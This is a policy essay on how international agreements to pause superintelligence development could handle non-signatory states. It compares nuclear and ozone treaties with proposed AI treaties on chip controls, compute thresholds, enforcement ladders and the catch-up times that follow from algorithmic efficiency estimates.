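Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. This difference could favour AI restraint, because a holdout that believed it would have no reason to hold out. Scher also admits that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous, so a holdout may well not believe it.

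A non-signatory might cause an AI agreement to collapse without training any models. Finke thinks that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which international law sometimes accepts as grounds for leaving a treaty. He also recommends a withdrawal clause like the NPT's, but with four months' notice instead of three. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has also taken about four months. No NPT member has left because India or Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, but neither country was about to overtake the United States.

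The main counterargument is that most outsiders can't act alone because they need chips they cannot make. In this respect, AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons. Many countries have uranium ore, and North Korea mined its own and built its own reactor. By contrast, Scher speculatively estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips. Nuclear suppliers never had such a narrow supply chain to guard. Even their leakier controls delayed Pakistan by years, and a delay of a few years would be enough to protect a two-year pause.

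In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say a halt may need to last several decades. They expect that a deal between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would fail in a couple of years, when the next developer caught up. They would therefore combine export controls with inspections and a low ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations for any training run. About 290 H100s could reach that ceiling in 100 days. At $40,000 each, they would cost less than $12 million, so controls that caught only frontier-sized orders would miss an order this small.

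To close that gap, Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the ceiling. The rule fits their aim, but it would require tracking clusters worth about half a million dollars each in every country, including those that had refused to sign. The IAEA similarly tracks small quantities of plutonium, but it does so in countries that have agreed to let it in.

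The reply is also weakest for China, the country that matters most. China already makes chips and could probably pool enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's, so supply controls would not make it a harmless holdout. An AI pause without China would be like an NPT without the Soviet Union. The reply is much stronger for France, Saudi Arabia or the UAE, as long as suppliers don't make exceptions. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group made one for India, India had already had the bomb for decades, and the exception let it buy fuel for power stations. Suppliers that exempted an AI holdout to keep a useful ally would be selling it chips, the one thing it needed to reach the frontier.

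## How agreements bring in or restrain non-members

The members of the nuclear and whaling agreements mostly dealt with holdouts case by case, and the United States often dropped its penalties against holdouts when it wanted something else from them. Some other treaties include rewards and penalties for non-members. Proposals for AI agreements borrow from these treaties, and some add a threat of force.

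### Trade limits on non-members

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and agreed to refuse products containing them, such as refrigerators. Non-members could still make the chemicals, but only for themselves and other non-members. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

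The trade limits were only part of the reason the agreement succeeded, since most industrial countries wanted a ban anyway. The limits probably mattered more to countries that cared less about the ozone layer than about their exports.

Such limits work better as membership grows. In the ten-state example, a state gains 1.5 by staying out. Suppose it loses 0.3 for each member that refuses to trade with it. With three members, it would lose only 0.9, so it would stay out. With six, it would lose 1.8, and every remaining state would do better by joining. The same agreement could therefore stall at three members or grow to all ten, depending on how many join at the start.

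The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members, so that developers who skip safety work can't undercut those who do it. This would be harder to enforce than the Montreal Protocol's trade rules on ozone-depleting chemicals. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but the protocol's members rejected as impractical a ban on goods made with the chemicals that didn't contain them. Software written by a non-member's AI would raise the same difficulty. During a pause, members would also give up more each year by keeping the ban, because non-members' models would improve while their own did not. The ban would do little to deter a government that wanted a model for its own army.

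### Tariffs on everything an outsider sells

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs*. Club members would each charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content. He modelled 15 regions, with tariffs from zero to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne.

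Without a tariff on non-members, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, participation was far from complete even with a 10% tariff, because a region saved so much by staying out.

Frontier AI may be closer to the $100 case. A 3% tariff would cost a country that sells $500 billion of goods a year to members at most about $15 billion a year. Leicht's joint middle-power laboratory would cost about $125 billion a year, so governments willing to pay for it would probably not give it up to avoid such a tariff. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and wanted trade law changed to prevent retaliation. China has answered American tariffs with its own, and it could also withhold rare earths.

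A narrower club would limit trade only in AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether states meet safety standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. This would stop members from buying from outsiders and reselling to the rest of the club.

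### Clauses that wait for enough members

A minimum participation clause lets a state sign early without fear of holding back alone, since the agreement binds nobody until enough others have joined. But the more states a clause names, the more of them can block the agreement by refusing to join.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The list was meant to bind every state likely to test a bomb, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. India objected to the clause and never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. The United States and China signed but have not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short.

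The drafters set a condition that was hard to meet. If each of 44 states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10%, compared with about 90% for two states.

Even so, the treaty may have had some effect. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon, and the signatories already pay for a worldwide network of sensors that would detect a test. But they can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. A similar delay would do more harm to an AI agreement, because no sensor can detect a training run from another continent.

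The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications to take effect, from countries that together used two-thirds of the world's ozone-damaging chemicals. Because it set a share rather than naming countries, no small country could hold it up. A similar threshold based on compute would be risky for AI. China has received only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, so an agreement could meet even an 85% threshold without it. It would be safer to require ratification by the United States and China by name and let other countries join later.

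### Paying states to join

Developing countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and didn't want to pay for replacing the chemicals that damaged it. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to cover these countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and the members promised up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals.

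Compute is the obvious benefit to share in an AI agreement. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's chips for socially useful purposes, and having richer members help poorer ones with technical advice and monitoring costs. Monitoring is an obstacle for small countries, which have less intelligence capacity. It is most expensive early on, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work.

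Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit sharing and trade the two most promising incentives. They add that frontier states may favour sharing AI technology because it would win them customers.

Most of these incentives would go to states with little frontier development to give up. They could still be worthwhile if they got those states to open their data centres to inspectors, but they wouldn't produce much restraint. They could also encourage other states to wait for a better offer. Chips, the most attractive incentive, are also what a state would need if it later broke the agreement.

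Scher and colleagues propose tighter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips. Chips last only a few years, so members could buy them fairly freely as long as inspectors tracked them. A chip factory would keep producing for much longer, and a state might join the agreement, build one and then leave. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would therefore need approval from both the United States and China.

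### Sabotage and force

Iran is the main recent example of a state coerced because other governments suspect it of seeking a banned technology, although it is a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges in 2010.

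The American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025 did further damage, but inspectors have been unable to visit the key sites since then, so other governments know less about what Iran still has. Large AI data centres should be easier to attack than an enrichment plant inside a mountain, because they stand above ground and need huge amounts of power. But bombing one would not destroy a model whose owner had copied the weights elsewhere, so an attack would be most effective against a state that couldn't replace its chips.

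### The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft uses nearly all these instruments. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for any run above 10²². American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and agree, whichever member state the run took place in. Developers could use only methods on an approved list.

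A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The further training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about seven times as much, so the limit would have stopped it. Scher and colleagues proposed it because they see no feasible way to prevent people from using weights already public.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member executive council, which other states might later join. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and place it in a monitored site. Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

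Non-members would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent monitored chips in member states, though members could end that too if necessary. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere, and MIRI says researchers who moved to a non-member state to continue such research should know they risk arrest.

If a state or group appeared to be working towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. In an emergency, members could skip the earlier steps. A member that used such measures would have to announce its targets and the conditions for stopping, and could not use them to take territory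 or change a government.

This ladder would apply to non-members as well as members. It would also apply to former members, who would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise their own large clusters, according to MIRI.

Scher and colleagues expect that the influence of the United States and China would draw in nearly all other states. They suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would be a reasonable way to handle its status, but Beijing would have to tolerate it.

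### Plan A and the conditional treaty

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries.

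Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's six authors, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the deal would start with the United States and China, then expand to every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The plan assumes that all the important chip companies are in the United States, China or states that depend on them, so the two governments could ensure that only licensed customers got new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced.

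The remaining 1.5% could matter. The five leading American developers alone used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is over 90,000. If one outsider gathered that many chips in one place, it would have enough to do four training runs at once, each the size of GPT-5's.

Plan A's most unusual feature would restrain its two main members. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that, under what is called mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. This would let China respond quickly to American cheating, but it would not directly restrain a country that never joined. For such countries, Plan A relies on control of the chip supply.

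Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would let developers continue above a compute threshold unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. National AI safety institutes would examine the models, and signatory governments would have to pause any that failed. The treaty would be effective only if the United States and China joined. Its listed provisions impose nothing on countries that don't sign, though trade limits or shared benefits could be added to encourage them to join.

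| Proposal | What it restrains | How third countries come in | What a refusing state faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ calculations and research that advances general AI | American and Chinese influence, access to chips | No chips, then sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, force |
| Plan A | The pace of AI, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Dependence on the two leaders for chips | No licence to buy new chips |
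| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a threshold that fail an audit | Shared benefits and trade | Possibly limits on trade in AI products |

A treaty's compute threshold also affects how many third countries need to cooperate. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals that would start regulating at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. A single H100 could perform 10²¹ calculations in about a month, while about 2,900 H100s could perform 10²⁵ in 100 days. A low threshold would catch more of the dangerous projects, but enforcing it would require help from many more governments.

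### Who gave the members the right?

A treaty normally cannot impose duties on a state that hasn't agreed to it. Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. But the Charter describes self-defence as a response to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Many governments would also dispute that the danger was great enough to justify bombing a country that had broken no agreement.

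The draft's safeguards have gaps. The executive council would review each use of force, but it would act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Other members could propose amendments but not pass or block them. A larger council in which the state under review had no veto would be fairer, but the United States and China would be less likely to accept it.

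Refusing to sell chips is easier to defend than attacking a data centre, because no state has a general right to buy chips. The refusal would still look unfair if members kept advanced AI for themselves. Offering non-members supervised access to existing models would partly address that unfairness.

### Could enforcement start a war?

Under the draft, members agree not to treat permitted attacks as aggression and not to retaliate against them. But the attacked state may well be a non-member, which has made no such commitment. If it had nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start a war that killed millions.

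Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort and that a clear threat makes it less likely to be needed. This is plausible for a government that believes the members will act. But MIRI concedes that if members with their own chips doubted they could stop an outsider, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

Plan A would create a different danger, because each power could cripple the other's economy by shutting down the other's chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a government might do this for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, China might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's and that it would gain from a shutdown on both sides. The paper also objects that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions. Without them, a dispute over a permitted experiment could leave each government to choose between giving way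 and shutting everything down.

Forethought worries about the compute that would build up under Plan A while AI development was slow. If the deal collapsed, this "dry tinder" could allow a much faster burst of progress than would have happened without the deal. The extra danger is small if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly have ended in disaster, but large if the race would probably have gone well. The power to shut down a rival's chips is meant to prevent such a burst, so the plan's safety depends heavily on that power, which also creates the plan's greatest diplomatic risk.

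### A state that makes its own chips

Chip controls and the threat of losing access have much less effect on China than on other states. All three proposals deal with this by making China a member from the start. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could produce the most advanced AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would also gradually wear out.

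In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks Plan A makes this sound too easy. He objects that it treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central. The plan also requires governments to account for about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although work on some essential inspection tools has not begun. A supplier state might refuse to cooperate, or demand a lot in return, well before that system was ready.

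Even a successful chip blockade would become less effective if outsiders kept improving their methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 145,000 H100s today would need about 600 in five years. This is their main reason for proposing to restrict research as well as chips. An outsider with few chips would probably make slower progress by itself, but members can't forbid its researchers to try.

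China's membership would solve the problem only while China remained a member. Under the draft's 12-month exit rule, a departing state is supposed to help disable the chips that would let it race. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without giving up its reactors, and China would have far more power than North Korea to ignore such a rule. China would also still have its chip factories.

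## Whether restraint needs near-universal membership

An agreement's membership is sufficient, even if not universal, when it covers every state and company that could reach the frozen frontier, the level at which the members stopped, before the agreement ends. Only two of the United Nations' 193 members are clearly at the frontier today, so a short pause might need very few signatures. A longer pause would need more, because states that are far behind now would have time to catch up.

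Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt "must extend to all countries". They give three reasons. A developer anywhere that lost control of a powerful enough AI could harm everyone. Countries outside the agreement would eventually be able to build such an AI. And members that saw a rival project coming might abandon the agreement and build the AI themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

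The same paper also says that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could probably bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. On this argument, the halt must stop everyone who could break it, but not everyone has to sign. Whether that difference matters depends on how many outsiders there are to stop and how soon they become dangerous.

### How much harm one outsider could do

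An outsider that reaches the level at which members paused has only built what they already have, so it would have to go further to create a new danger of losing control. Catching up is enough to raise the risk of misuse, because the outsider could publish a model of a kind that members had kept on their own servers. Whether an outsider could catch up is therefore a cautious test of who has to join a pause meant to prevent loss of control, and about the right test for a pause meant to prevent misuse.

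In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates how much danger remains when one country pauses and another doesn't. The model covers the same period as his model of racing laboratories, up to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a leader and a follower six months behind both race through this period, the estimated risk of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months, puts its research compute into safety and then resumes, the risk falls to 29%. If the follower pauses too, the risk falls only slightly further, to 27%.

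That result, which seems to show that the follower's membership hardly matters, assumes that the danger ends once either country finishes, for example because the winner can then stop the other's project. If the follower also finishes its project, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Even a two-year pause by both countries would then leave a 79% risk, because the follower still finishes with less safety knowledge.

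The follower's safety research makes a large difference. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the 94% would fall to 62%. If it kept its own slower research but adopted half of the leader's safety findings, the figure would be 47%. Members could therefore reduce the danger from an outsider by sharing their safety research with it. Like Gan's other figures, these percentages are illustrations.

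### How long an outsider would need

Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers multiply the amount of computation by this gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. If an outsider has a fraction f of the effective compute it needs, and its effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it catches up in log(1/f)/log(g) years.

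Suppose reaching the frozen frontier requires a training run the size of Grok 4's, which would take about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. An outsider with one hundredth as many chips has 1,450 H100s, worth about $58 million. The growth rates in the next table are illustrative assumptions.

| Assumed growth each year | Starting with one tenth | Starting with one hundredth | Starting with one thousandth |
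|---|---|---|---|
| Compute fivefold, efficiency threefold | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| No growth in compute, efficiency threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| No growth in compute, efficiency 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11 years | 17 years |

These are the times until the outsider could begin a suitable training run, which would take another 100 days. The fivefold growth rate is roughly how fast computation in the largest training runs has been increasing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers with good access to chips achieved that rate, so it is a poor guide to how fast an outsider facing export controls could add computation. It is also a poor guide for a rich state with a willing supplier, which could buy a hundred times as many chips in a single order.

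For the outsider with one hundredth, freezing its supply of chips adds about two and a half years. Also slowing its efficiency gains adds another seven. Chip controls could therefore be enough for a short agreement, but a long one depends much more on how quickly training methods improve.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If the frozen frontier required all of Colossus 2, an outsider with only Horinger and no new chips would need 2.4 years to reach it, assuming efficiency triples each year. China has other data centres and could combine them, so this isn't a forecast for China.

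### How fast efficiency is improving

A threefold gain each year is towards the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that imply the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three- to fourfold a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimates a threefold gain from changes in the cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

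Other methods give faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with the computation used to train them. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, or ninefold among the models with the best methods, with a range of 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year among the most efficient models released between 2023 and 2025.

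Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews studies whose estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he says his guess might change from one day to the next. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and few tests stay hard enough to compare models over many years.

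The table shows how long an outsider with one hundredth of the needed effective compute would take to reach the full amount at each rate if it got no new chips.

| Source | Efficiency gain each year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
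| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

The main reason to expect slower progress under chip controls is that some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on very small models. Together, the improvements it tested made training only about eight times as efficient at that size, whereas an earlier estimate of the gain over a decade was 22,000-fold. Most of the difference comes from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the previous design grows with the size of the training run.

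According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, methods became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose training runs kept growing, but only 155 times as efficient for a run held at 10¹⁸ calculations. The second figure is a gain of about 1.9-fold a year, which would give the outsider in the example 7.2 years. Most of that gain came from adopting the Transformer, which every developer already uses, so future gains could be slower still, and this is the best argument for the 1.5-fold case.

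That comparison is not conclusive, because 1,450 H100s could do about five million times as many calculations in 100 days as the run it used. There is also little evidence on whether the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress, depend on size in the same way. Forethought nevertheless thinks that a firm cap on training runs would work better than Scher and colleagues assume, and that banning research would be less necessary.

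Until a follower reaches the frozen frontier, it may improve faster than these experiments suggest, because it can learn from existing models. Epoch AI gives an early example of distillation in which a smaller model kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the computation. This advantage ends once the follower has no better model to copy. The faster estimates are therefore more relevant to how soon an outsider could catch up, and the slower ones to how quickly it could advance beyond the frontier.

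Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would shorten the 4.2 years in the example to 2.4, perhaps with little warning.

### Why catch-up time shrinks during a pause

In Gan's example, two countries both pause, with one six months behind the other. If the follower breaks the agreement at once, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it breaks the agreement after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.74 months.

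Neither country's models have improved in the meantime, but both countries' compute has doubled every six months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which means that speed doubles every year. The follower has the same distance to cover but can now cover it much faster. Inspectors who compared only the two countries' models would see the same gap throughout.

The model covers two countries, so applying it to a third is an inference. A non-signatory also has no commitment to break, so it may begin catching up on the first day of the agreement. The shrinking catch-up time matters most for a country that starts late, after a change of government or once its data centres are ready.

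Gan gives a formula for how long a follower that learns nothing from the leader would take to catch up. Suppose a third country is 18 months behind and has one hundredth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate as the leader's. It would catch up in 35 months if it started at once. If it did no frontier research for two years, it would then need only 17 months, so waiting would delay its arrival by only about six months. Members would therefore be unwise to treat a country as harmless because it had no frontier project, if it was still buying chips.

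The same equations imply that an outsider whose compute didn't grow would need about nine years, no matter when it started. Waiting shortens that time only if the outsider keeps getting more compute, which gives members a strong reason to control chip sales from the first day. But nine years is probably an overestimate, because Gan's equations don't include efficiency gains that an outsider could pick up from published research.

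### Whether members would leave

The United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 supports the claim that members will leave an agreement because of outsiders. The 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush justified leaving by saying that the treaty hindered defences against attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, none of which had signed it. He also cited the changes since the Soviet Union's collapse, so outsiders were only part of his stated reason.

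Finke chose his four-month notice period with such outsiders in mind. It matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have capped the size of training runs, and a non-signatory that was far behind has acquired enough chips for a run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre.

If members gave notice on the day construction began, they would be free to train larger models at about the time the outsider's data centre opened. They would start from better models and should stay ahead. If they noticed the construction three months late, they would not be free to do so until the outsider was finishing its first 100-day run. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent such a build-up, so good chip tracking would allow a longer notice period. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic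 chance of reaching the frontier.

A clause like this could end an agreement before the outsider had trained anything. Members could respond less drastically by raising the cap just enough to stay ahead. Finke already expects members to relax the cap in steps, though he would tie those steps to progress on safety.

An outsider that passes the frozen frontier hasn't necessarily won, so members also have less reason to leave than they may think. In one of Gan's cases, the leader waits for three years while the follower starts at once and overtakes it. The leader then resumes with far more compute and finishes first, less than four months later. The leader could avoid being overtaken by spending just under 1% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

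Staying ahead this way protects a country's lead much more than its safety. If the leader spends 0.85% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety, the risk of catastrophe is still 67%, and almost all of it comes from the follower. Leaving the agreement and racing at full speed would raise the risk to 80%. A government that fears an accident abroad therefore gains little by leaving, and one that fears losing its lead can often wait before leaving. The claim that members will leave is most convincing when the outsider has nearly as much compute as they do, as China might in a few years.

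The AI Futures Project's Plan A lets members continue developing AI for a related reason. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by Rodriguez and Cox, says a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open, regulated ones. Under a complete halt, such a project would only have to catch up to a fixed level of capability. The summary also quotes the AI Futures Project as thinking that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so".

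### How many members an agreement would need

The efficiency estimates imply a rough rule for who a pause has to cover. The table shows how many H100s would be enough, by the end of a pause, to repeat the 145,000-chip run in 100 days. Anyone with that many chips and a capable research team would have to be a member or be under members' control.

| Length of pause | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
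|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 64,000 | 16,000 | 1,450 |
| Five years | 19,000 | 600 | 1 or 2 |
| Ten years | 2,500 | 2 or 3 | Less than one |

The smallest numbers in the table are hard to believe, since many efficiency improvements do little for small training runs. But the table shows that uncertainty about efficiency affects the answer more than the number of states that could reach the frontier today does.

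The United States and China could probably sustain a pause by themselves for about a year, because most newcomers would need longer than that to build a data centre and train a frontier model. The two countries might manage two years if they refused to sell chips to anyone else and could supervise the large clusters already abroad. South Korea's planned 260,000 Nvidia chips are four times the highest figure in the two-year row of the table, so a pause of that length would be hard to sustain without its cooperation.

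The two governments would also have to keep trusting each other. If each side needed two months to restart its programme after catching the other cheating, monitoring in Gan's main example would become too expensive after 10.9 months instead of 18.9. If both did the same verified safety research during the pause, cooperation would be worth more to them and could last 25.5 months.

A small group could maintain restraint for longer. It would need to include the United States and China, the states that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and those with large data centres or strong developers, such as the UAE and France, which might be about a dozen governments in all. If every outsider had at most one hundredth of the needed compute and could get no more, it would take about four years for an outsider's compute to become sufficient if efficiency improved threefold a year, or two years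 if it improved tenfold a year.

Untraced chips could matter more to this group than non-signatories. Astral Codex Ten reports a Plan A estimate that over 90,000 H100-equivalents could go untraced. If training efficiency tripled every year for five years, those chips would be enough for 150 separate groups to repeat the Grok 4 training run.

A pause of more than about five years would need nearly all states to join, unless efficiency gains were slow, because governments would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, and only the host state can easily search for them. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside a monitored site. If efficiency tripled each year, those chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run after a little over eight years. A company or private group could then break the pause without its government's knowledge, even if every government had signed. Holding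 the pause for longer would require restrictions on research as well as chips.

If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year without new chips, the same small group could be enough for about 11 years. Nobody knows which rate would apply, because no government has ever frozen the supply of AI chips. The small group could start alone, measure each year how much computation developers need to match a fixed set of older models, and bring in more states as that amount fell.
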